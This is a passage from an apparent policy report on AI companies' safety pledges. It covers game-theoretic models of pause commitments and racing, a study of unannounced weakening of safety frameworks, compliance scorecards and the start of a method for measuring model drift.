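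An AI company that pledges to pause if a model crosses a capability threshold is in a similar position. Much of the benefit comes early, as customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company already has these, and pausing can only hurt it. A rational listener therefore gives the pledge less weight from the start. The insurance firm should be just as suspicious of a promise to support a model for a long time, because its supplier most wants to be believed before the firm has built anything. Listeners have even more reason to doubt a company than Kydland and Prescott's government, which wanted what was best for everyone, because a company has interests of its own.

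### When a pledge to pause is credible

A pledge becomes credible if breaking it costs the company something later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing costs a company 8 once, and that keeping people's trust is worth 1 in every later period. If the company breaks its pledge, it loses that trust for good. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9 a benefit of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. The company keeps its word if:

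d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d) ≥ 8

This requires d to be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. If d is 0.9, the future trust is worth 9 and the company pauses, but if d is 0.85, the trust is worth about 5.7 and the company breaks its promise.

The value of d depends on both a company's patience and the chance that its reputation will keep mattering. A company that discounts the future by 5 per cent a period, and sees a 10 per cent chance each period that its reputation will stop mattering, has a d of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it would not pause.

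| Situation | What future trust must be worth | Lowest d at which the company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing costs 8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| A breach also brings a certain penalty of 3 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Rivals pause too, so pausing costs only 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Rivals pause and a breach brings a penalty of 3 | 0 | any |
| Outsiders notice a breach only half the time | 16 | 0.94 |
| Pausing turns out to cost 12 | 12 | 0.92 |

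The legal penalty has to be large to matter. If one unit is $100 million, the pause costs $800 million, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation lowers the threshold by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A court order blocking the model's release would do far more, because it would remove the gain from breaking the promise. The fifth row shows how much credibility a promise loses when it is vague or private.

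The calculation assumes that customers never forgive a breach, which makes a company more likely to pause. If trust returned after five periods, a company could never lose more than 5 from a breach, and no company would pause, however patient.

A company can also make its pledge credible by changing its own options. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is impossible or very costly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI, separates costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the tempting option. An AI company would send a costly signal by paying a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its pledge. Giving an outside body a veto over releases would be closer to a foreclosure guarantee. Stronger guarantees are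 harder to escape if the promise turns out to be a mistake.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little in a race

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace frontier model development, and the heads of several rivals agreed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines whether they could do this through individual promises. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. A company is more likely to win a commercial prize if it reaches AI that surpasses human experts earlier. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the stakes of all three.

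Each company keeps the whole benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger that the speed adds. Gan works out how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it:

N × r + k × (N − 1) × s

Here N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, k the advantage in the contest from each month's lead, and s the prize's share of the industry's potential gains. With three companies, r at 0.25 per cent, k at 0.075 and s at one half, the result is about 8.3 per cent, equivalent to one month's exposure to a monthly catastrophe risk of that size. A single rule for all three companies would justify the delay at 0.25 per cent, because delaying would not change any company's chance of winning.

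In Gan's baseline, the racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into capabilities from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

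One company's restraint can lead its rivals to speed up. In Gan's three-company case, a small slowdown by one company makes the others slow down too if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps by surviving, but makes them speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

The White House accord adds audits but sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in this model. If the audits led every company to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the companies would also raise their research share to 75 per cent, which would offset part of the gain. With a common rule and the same safety effort, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent.

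Companies may not be free to agree on such a rule among themselves. Gan notes that it would raise competition law questions, and that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise them.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A company can try to escape the race by promising to pause only if others do. The table shows one company's payoffs against a single rival. The numbers are invented and match the earlier example, where a company gains 8 by racing instead of pausing if its rival races, and 3 if its rival pauses.

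| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 2 | −8 |
| Company races | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains by racing. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both paused. Now suppose each can sign a binding promise to pause if the other has signed too. A company that signs gets 2 if the rival also signs and 0 otherwise. A company that refuses gets 0 either way, so signing is never worse than refusing and may be better. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such promises to Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site that collects money only if enough people pledge. It suggests that future AI agents running companies might agree not to build systems beyond certain capabilities without safeguards, "so long as others do the same". Anthropic's safety policy already makes some of the company's intentions depend on what competitors do.

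Promises between rivals usually lack an outside enforcer, so each side has to enforce them by threatening to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies when this threat is enough. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

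The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of top speed. An equilibrium is a pattern in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Below a disaster rate of (1 − g)(a − b), racing is the only equilibrium. Above (1 − g)a, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing forever is not. Between the two rates, both are equilibria. If a = 2, b = 1 and g = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

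In this middle range, both firms do better if they pace together, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Each can instead promise to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever once either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the danger is low enough for the threat to race to be credible, this conditional promise sustains pacing exactly when each firm does at least as well under mutual pacing as under mutual racing.

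Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could shorten it. The transparency report that California requires at deployment comes too late to help.

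An agreement between rivals can work at first and fail later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In the worked example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. The agreement holds until month 18.9, when the cost of monitoring closely enough exceeds what a country gains by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Such an agreement may therefore need stronger inspections each year.

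Conditional promises also have drawbacks. Suppose five companies are each 80 per cent likely to pause, independently of each other, and each has promised to pause only if all the others do. The promises take effect in 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). If four out of five are enough, they take effect in 74 per cent, but then a fifth company that keeps racing may get ahead of the other four. Either way, outsiders are less certain of the outcome, because they have to predict what every company will do instead of just one. And if a company judges for itself whether its rivals have kept their promises, it has a reason to find that they haven't.

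Countries might sometimes pause AI development without a bargain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and allows the cost of uncontrolled AI to exceed the benefit of winning. A state that is well ahead may then pause, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

### Voluntary commitments that firms can refuse

Penalties for unsafe development can go wrong too, if they punish risks worth taking. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to avoid this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They started from the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) and used evolutionary game theory, in which firms copy others that are doing better, with occasional random changes, instead of calculating the best strategy.

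In one model, two firms race towards a large prize. A safe firm pays a small cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. If the chance of disaster is below a third, both firms do better by taking the risk. If it is above about 78 per cent, firms choose safety without any pressure. Between those values, both firms would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

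This example assumes that an unsafe firm faces a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and it ignores the small costs and benefits along the way. Two safe firms each expect half the prize per unit of time. An unsafe firm racing a safe one wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40 per cent of the time, so it expects 0.6 of the prize per unit of time. Each firm therefore has a reason to cheat on a safe rival, but if both are unsafe, each expects only 0.3.

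The study then let firms commit to safety before the race. The agreement holds only if both commit. If a firm commits and then cuts corners, either the other firm or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A firm that punishes the other also slows itself down. Nobody can punish a firm that never committed. The most successful firms in the middle range commit, punish cheats, and play safe only with partners who have also committed, so firms that openly take risks can't exploit them.

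When firms in the model could commit to safety, they took risks openly where the danger was low and were mostly safe where it was high. Without that option, punishment that slowed its target a lot and the punisher only a little pushed firms into safety even where both would have gained by taking risks. The commitments needed real penalties, because when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms survived by committing and then breaking their word. An AI company that signs a safety pledge for its reputation and quietly ignores it would be doing the same.

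The finding about over-regulation depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the firm that caused it. "Over-regulation" therefore means only that firms earn less than they could. If a disaster also harmed the public, safety would be worth enforcing at a lower chance of disaster, and the freedom to refuse a commitment would look much less attractive.

### Users who trust only effective regulators

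Outside enforcement has an incentive problem of its own, which Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, examined with three populations: users, AI companies and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, companies whether to follow safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Let c be the cost of enforcement, v the cost of punishing a company, x the share of users who trust AI and y the share of companies that comply. In the basic version, a regulator's gain from enforcing is:

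−c − x(1 − y)v

This is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing and companies stop complying, however severe the punishment. Paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch helps only partly. In some simulations it led to a cycle in which regulators enforced, companies complied, regulators stopped because there was nobody left to catch, and unsafe companies came back.

Users can instead adopt AI only when they know that the regulator does its job. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses the funding that comes with adoption. If all users do this and all companies comply, the regulator's gain from enforcing is its funding minus the cost of enforcement. In the simulations, the funding was 4. When enforcement cost 0.5, the regulator gained 3.5 by enforcing, and the system settled on trust, enforcement and safe development. When enforcement cost 5, the regulator lost 1, and this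 outcome did not last. Careful users could even end up worse off, because they refused AI that would have been useful to them despite its flaws.

The model assumes that everyone knows each regulator's reputation and that users cannot choose between AI products, but its mechanism is still relevant to company promises. A company that grades itself on its own safety goals resembles the regulator in the model's basic version, unless customers leave when the grading proves unreliable.

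*Trust or Check?* (2026) adds that users must keep checking AI companies. It models repeated dealings between the two and defines trust as checking less often. If users trust completely, companies evolve towards shifting more and more risk onto them. Easier checking helps users find the right amount of trust. This is an argument for stable rules, since users who have to reread a policy every month will soon stop reading it.

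### The downstream developer as an investor

The insurance firm must instead decide whether to build on a service that may disappear. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck are the economists best known for the theory of such decisions. A firm loses most of the money it spends on a specialised product if the product fails, so building today also means giving up the chance to wait and learn more. Pindyck counts this lost chance as a real cost, like the price of a machine.

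Suppose building the claims software costs 100. It is worth 150 if the firm keeps access to its supplier's model and 40 if the supplier withdraws it, and the chance of withdrawal is 30 per cent. Building now yields on average:

0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 40 − 100 = 17

This is a profit, so a simple calculation says build. If the firm waits a year, it learns whether the model will stay, and builds only if it will. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, waiting yields:

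0.7 × (150 − 100) / 1.1 = 31.8

The firm waits. Teaching notes by the economist Jinhua Zhao contain an example of the same form, in which investing now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 30. The notes list four conditions for waiting to have value: the payoff must be uncertain, the firm must be able to learn by delaying, it must be free to delay, and the investment must be impossible or costly to reverse.

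Now suppose the supplier promises long notice before any withdrawal. The firm can use the time to move to another model and keep serving its customers, which raises the value of the product in the bad case from 40 to 100. Building now yields 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 100 − 100 = 35. Waiting still yields 31.8, because the product would only break even in the bad case, so the firm builds at once.

The notice rule did not change how often the supplier withdraws models. Without notice, the supplier would have to cut the chance of withdrawal from 30 to about 7 per cent to get the same decision. A supplier may find it much easier to promise notice than to promise that its models will stay available permanently.

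The firm also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the supplier will keep it, building now yields 26 and the firm goes on waiting. It needs to be at least 82 per cent sure that the supplier will keep the promise before it builds. A notice period in a contract might make it that sure, but the same period on a web page that the supplier can edit may not.

| Situation | Build now | Wait a year | Decision |
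|---|---|---|---|
| No notice rule | 17 | 31.8 | Wait |
| Notice rule, fully believed | 35 | 31.8 | Build |
| Notice rule, believed at 50 per cent | 26 | 31.8 | Wait |
| No notice rule, but a year's delay loses 30 in sales | 17 | 12.7 | Build |

The last row shows how much the example depends on waiting costing the firm little. If rivals would take enough of the market during the year, the firm builds immediately, with or without notice. The example also assumes that one year settles the question completely, that the firm cares only about average payoffs, and that it can salvage no more than the 40. It leaves out the supplier's cost of keeping an old model running to honor the notice. The firm gains only 3.2 from the rule (35 − 31.8). Its customers may gain more, because they get the product a year earlier, and get it in cases where the firm would otherwise never have built it.

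Waiting can be worth a great deal in models with more realistic uncertainty. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) let costs and benefits change continuously and found that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the insurance example, the average benefit without notice is only 1.17 times the cost. Pindyck studied how much capacity firms build and found that even moderate uncertainty makes a firm build much less than it would if it could undo the investment.

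### Numbers that nobody has measured

All these results depend on assumed numbers. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the calibration illustrative. At 25 per cent, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

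*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly danger and to limit how long development is delayed. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In the paper's scenario, the promises conflict if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed. A company that published both limits today would not know whether it could keep them both.

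Some of the other numbers are easier to find. Researchers can count how often AI companies withdraw models and how much notice they give, and downstream developers know roughly what it costs them to switch. The value of a company's reputation is harder to estimate, and so is the weight its managers place on the future, which may change with the next funding round. Gan's results show that better numbers could change the direction of a predicted effect as well as its size, because one company's restraint can either slow its rivals or spur them on, depending on how large the prize is.

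## Document studies: how published commitments change and whether they are kept

Reputation holds a company to a promise only when outsiders notice that the company has broken or rewritten it. Most studies of what outsiders can notice have scored the commitments that companies had in force on a given date, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the same documents.

### How Zhu counted changes

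Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after the Seoul summit, and anything the companies published about their revisions. Zhu traced twelve revisions by seven companies line by line. xAI made four of these and explained none, so only the other eight could show how much of a revision a company discloses.

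The unit of the study is a sentence in which a company commits to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Plain descriptions of current practice count as firm commitments, because policy documents normally state standing rules in the present tense. The twelve revisions produced 710 entries, including newly added commitments.

Each entry has one of six outcomes: the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. Rewording alone doesn't count as a change. A change is material only if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what the company discloses or what happens as a result.

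For every material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the company's own explanation of the revision would learn that this commitment had moved in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the explanation names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but gives neither the direction nor the substance, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

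strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

### One revision worked through

Anthropic's revision of its RSP from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, was the largest in the study. Version 2.2 contained 69 commitments. Anthropic kept nine without material change, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. It also added 26 new ones, for a total of 86 material changes (4 + 56 + 26).

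Anthropic published more than 14,000 words of explanation. Of the 86 changes, Zhu judged that Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 67 per cent (58/86) on the strict count, which includes partially announced changes, and 31 per cent (27/86) on the lenient count, which excludes them.

In the old policy, Anthropic promised to delete model weights in some circumstances. The new policy drops this promise, and Zhu counts the change as announced because Anthropic explained that it was replacing firm unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. The old policy also required a full assessment of any model that had grown roughly fourfold in effective computing power. Anthropic told readers that it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the fourfold trigger, so this change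 is partially announced. Anthropic silently removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold. The commitment to independent security audits also changed silently. It remains only in a looser form, in a separate compliance document that Anthropic's explanation never connected to the audits.

Readers of the explanation could learn that Anthropic was loosening its commitments, and roughly why, but they would have had to compare the two texts to find out which commitments it was loosening.

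### What the eight revisions have in common

In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading (64 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69), and 118 were silent on the lenient reading (30 per cent, 26 to 35). Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 had the lowest strict rate, at 48 per cent, and Microsoft's had the highest, at 86 per cent. Anthropic's two revisions account for 42 per cent of the changes, but the strict rate without them is similar, at 66 per cent.

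The rates depend on the unit counted, because one unannounced change that affects three commitments counts three times. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated all changes in a section as announced if the company had announced any of them, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

When companies changed existing commitments, they mostly loosened them. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve revisions, 230, or 75 per cent (70 to 80), weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company is left out. Companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these additions are counted, the 230 changes make up a little under half of all material changes. A framework can therefore become longer and cover more topics while its older commitments become weaker.

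Weakenings were also harder to see. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of them were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to name the subject without giving the direction when they had weakened a commitment. For instance, when Google DeepMind dropped the example "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

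This result is less secure than the headline rates. It rests on only 54 strengthenings, four of them in Anthropic's large revision. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but in Anthropic's case the margin was two percentage points. The usual significance test gives a 2 per cent probability of a gap this large by chance. However, it assumes that every change is independent, and changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement.

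Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for why weakened commitments go unannounced more often than strengthened ones. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote about the Challenger disaster and described how specialisation prevents any one part of an organisation from seeing all of the organisation's deviations. On this account, the people who write a change log record the changes they meant to make and miss the others. That would explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why more of them are weakenings than strengthenings. The second explanation, that organisations show outsiders a more flattering structure than the one they work by, fits the pattern better. Zhu does not infer a motive, however, because the staff who write the announcements may just be keen on the new measures.

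### Marked-up versions

Lists of changes did slightly better than prose announcements, with strict rates of 61 and 70 per cent, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. Longer explanations hardly helped. The number of separate items a company listed mattered more, although Microsoft listed only six items for 21 material changes.

A redline, a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked, shows every change. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for the major one from 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu checked the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, in full and found five material changes to 61 commitments, all visible in the redline. If Anthropic had published only its change log and version history, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict reading.

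A redline leaves readers to work out which changes matter. This one marked fifteen passages, six of them purely editorial. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing that showed whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

Companies also replace files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such cases, most of them trivial. In one case, Meta deleted a few words from version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. Copies of version 1.1 downloaded a month or two apart could therefore contain different commitments.

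### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model first coded the 710 entries using a written codebook. Zhu then judged 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The results of three new runs of the model differed from these codes often enough that Zhu re-examined 249 entries, had the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose policy is the most heavily represented document in the sample.

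The re-examination reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. Two other Claude models that coded a sample of fifty entries agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material, and nearly as well on what had happened to each commitment. They agreed only moderately on whether the company had announced a change, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding that companies mostly loosen existing commitments is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how many changes went unannounced.

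The figures also have no baseline. Nobody has measured how many changes banks or airlines leave out when they explain revisions to their published safety rules, so 64 per cent may be unusually high or ordinary.

### How much there is to keep

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores depended partly on how definite the commitments were, so "we may consider" earned fewer points than "we will".

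The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. No company reached 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A company that matched its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore due to choice rather than missing knowledge.

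The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it measures documents, not conduct, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly and a poorly disciplined one that makes good promises scores well. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores also age quickly. The top score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so it describes promises that the company has since changed in 86 places.

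### Did companies act on their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues come closest to testing companies' conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examines the commitments that companies made from July 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored sixteen companies on them. A company got a point for each question if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described.

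OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, got four. The average was about 54 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which its own company scores rule out.)

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep the details of how they protect their model weights private. Some of the points awarded are equally weak evidence that a company kept its commitments. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting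 children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, which makes it hard to decide, for example, whether a company has kept a promise to work on "advancing privacy". They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

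The study cannot show that the commitments changed what the companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better, in which case the pledge partly described what those companies were already doing.

The September 2026 accord gives future scorers even less detail to assess. It is 308 words long. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to* (2026) reported that the administration had not yet explained how the accord would work. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, told the newspaper that it was "no substitute for hard law".

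Evidence that companies have broken promises in their own frameworks is scattered. Stelling and colleagues describe one clear case. xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

### The review of July 2026

In July 2026, a public radio programme from NPR and Boston's WBUR reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some of their safety protocols (WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026)). The story was based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a twice-yearly report card.

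The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas. It used public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew, weighing the headings as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

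News outlets reported the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned a pledge to pause on their own if a model came too close to a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers add their own safety controls. Both points are relevant to the grades but matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. The reviewer's claim about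 damage across the industry is harder to check, and the index does not measure that damage.

Zhu found that companies announced several of their most important retreats from published commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its unilateral pledge. Meta recorded in its change log that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI listed a new clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. However, in an earlier loosening, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause when it could not meet its own safety procedures with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision.

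Overall grades can also hide the changes that matter most to a reader. Anthropic received a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, though it gave up its pause pledge in between.

### Learning, weakening or editing

A company that loosens a commitment may be correcting a mistake. Suppose it sets a threshold at a score of 50 on a test of biological knowledge, then finds that models scoring 60 still give a novice no useful help. Raising the threshold to 70 would count as a weakening under Zhu's codebook, which records how tightly a text binds the company, not whether the tighter text is better. Stelling and colleagues point out that published wording can also get vaguer while internal practice improves.

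Editing is the easiest kind of change to recognise. If the old and new wording would lead to the same decision in every case a reader can think of, the company has only edited the text. Zhu's materiality rules formalise this test.

If a company revises a commitment because it has learned something, there should be evidence from before the revision that it can publish, such as a test result, an incident or a clause that people had misread. Anthropic published such evidence on a small scale when it reported that readers had interpreted its research threshold in two ways. Learning should also make some rules stricter and others looser, since some old rules will turn out to have been too lax. Google DeepMind's revision to version 3.1, which strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, looks more like this than Anthropic's version 3.0, which strengthened four and weakened 56. The comparison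 isn't decisive, because one discovery can justify many changes in the same direction, and Anthropic's 26 additions may make up for some of what it removed.

Outsiders can also look for clues in a revision's timing by applying the old text to models the company released around then and checking whether the change made a difference. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test xAI's safeguards. xAI published no explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concluded that the thresholds were badly designed or found them inconvenient.

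### Listing changes as well as justifying them

SB 53 already requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU Code requires a change log that describes how and why a framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general statement. Zhu's strict rate did not improve after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it, although these are too few revisions to show the law's effect.

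Zhu proposes an additional duty to list every material change to a commitment and whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. The table compares what four companies published with what such a list might contain.

| Revision | What the company published about the change | Possible entry in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Review of the framework at least every 12 months instead of every 6. Weaker |
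| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Definitions of capability levels "sharpened" | "2x" example and 2020–2024 baseline removed from the research threshold. Weaker |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Nothing | Promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments replaced by optional outside evaluation. Weaker |
| Meta, 2026 | High-risk response changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | The same, marked as weaker |

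Microsoft gave a reason, but readers still had to look up whether reviews would become more or less frequent. Meta's entry already does almost everything Zhu asks for, which suggests that the duty is feasible.

The work would be modest for large companies. The eight revisions contained an average of 49 material changes, ranging from 21 at Microsoft to 86 in Anthropic's version 3.0. If a policy specialist and a lawyer each spent an hour on every entry, which is a guess, Anthropic's list would have taken 172 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Smaller revisions would take far less time, so a company that often updates a few clauses at a time would have little extra work. Outsiders who want to follow the changes now each have to make the same comparison, so Kaplow's argument for rules applies here too.

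Companies may worry more about liability. With nine states suing OpenAI over its public statements about safety, few lawyers will want a client to label its own commitment "weaker". But listing a change also protects a company, because it is then hard to accuse it of hiding the change. The more serious risk is that companies make fewer specific commitments, because they might later have to list changes to them. A list requirement would then make revisions easier to follow but the frameworks less useful. SB 53 limits this risk a little by prescribing the topics a framework must cover, but it doesn't prescribe how precisely.

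A simpler version would require only a redline, which software produces in seconds. It would show every change, but readers would have to sort the important from the trivial, and a company could bury one serious deletion among hundreds of small edits. Requiring companies to also state whether changes strengthen or weaken a commitment seems reasonable, because the coders agreed closely on this and on which changes were material, even though they agreed poorly on what a company had announced.

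Outsiders could compile lists of changes without a new law. The EU's AI Office could do so because it receives each updated framework within five business days, and a nonprofit called the Midas Project already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. These lists would lack the company's reasons for the changes, and a regulator could not treat them as the company's own statement.

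## Measurements of deployed services: changes in behaviour, access and terms

Anyone who saves both versions of a safety framework can compare them. But when a company updates a model, the old version often becomes unavailable, so outsiders can detect the change only if they tested the model beforehand and kept its answers. Researchers therefore send a model the same prompts with the same settings on different dates and compare the answers.

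### Telling drift from noise

Models generate text partly at random, so even an unchanged model gives different answers on different days. To measure this noise, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows the null test from laboratory measurement. The tester samples the same model twice and compares the samples. The true difference is zero, so any difference between the samples is noise. Kaplan also wants testers who find no drift to report how large a change they could have missed.

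The insurance firm could apply this to its own software. Say it runs 500 old claims through the model in March and gets 470 right, then repeats the test in June and gets 460 right. Let w be the number of claims that went from right to wrong and r the number that went from wrong to right. The firm can then calculate:

z = (w − r)/√(w + r)

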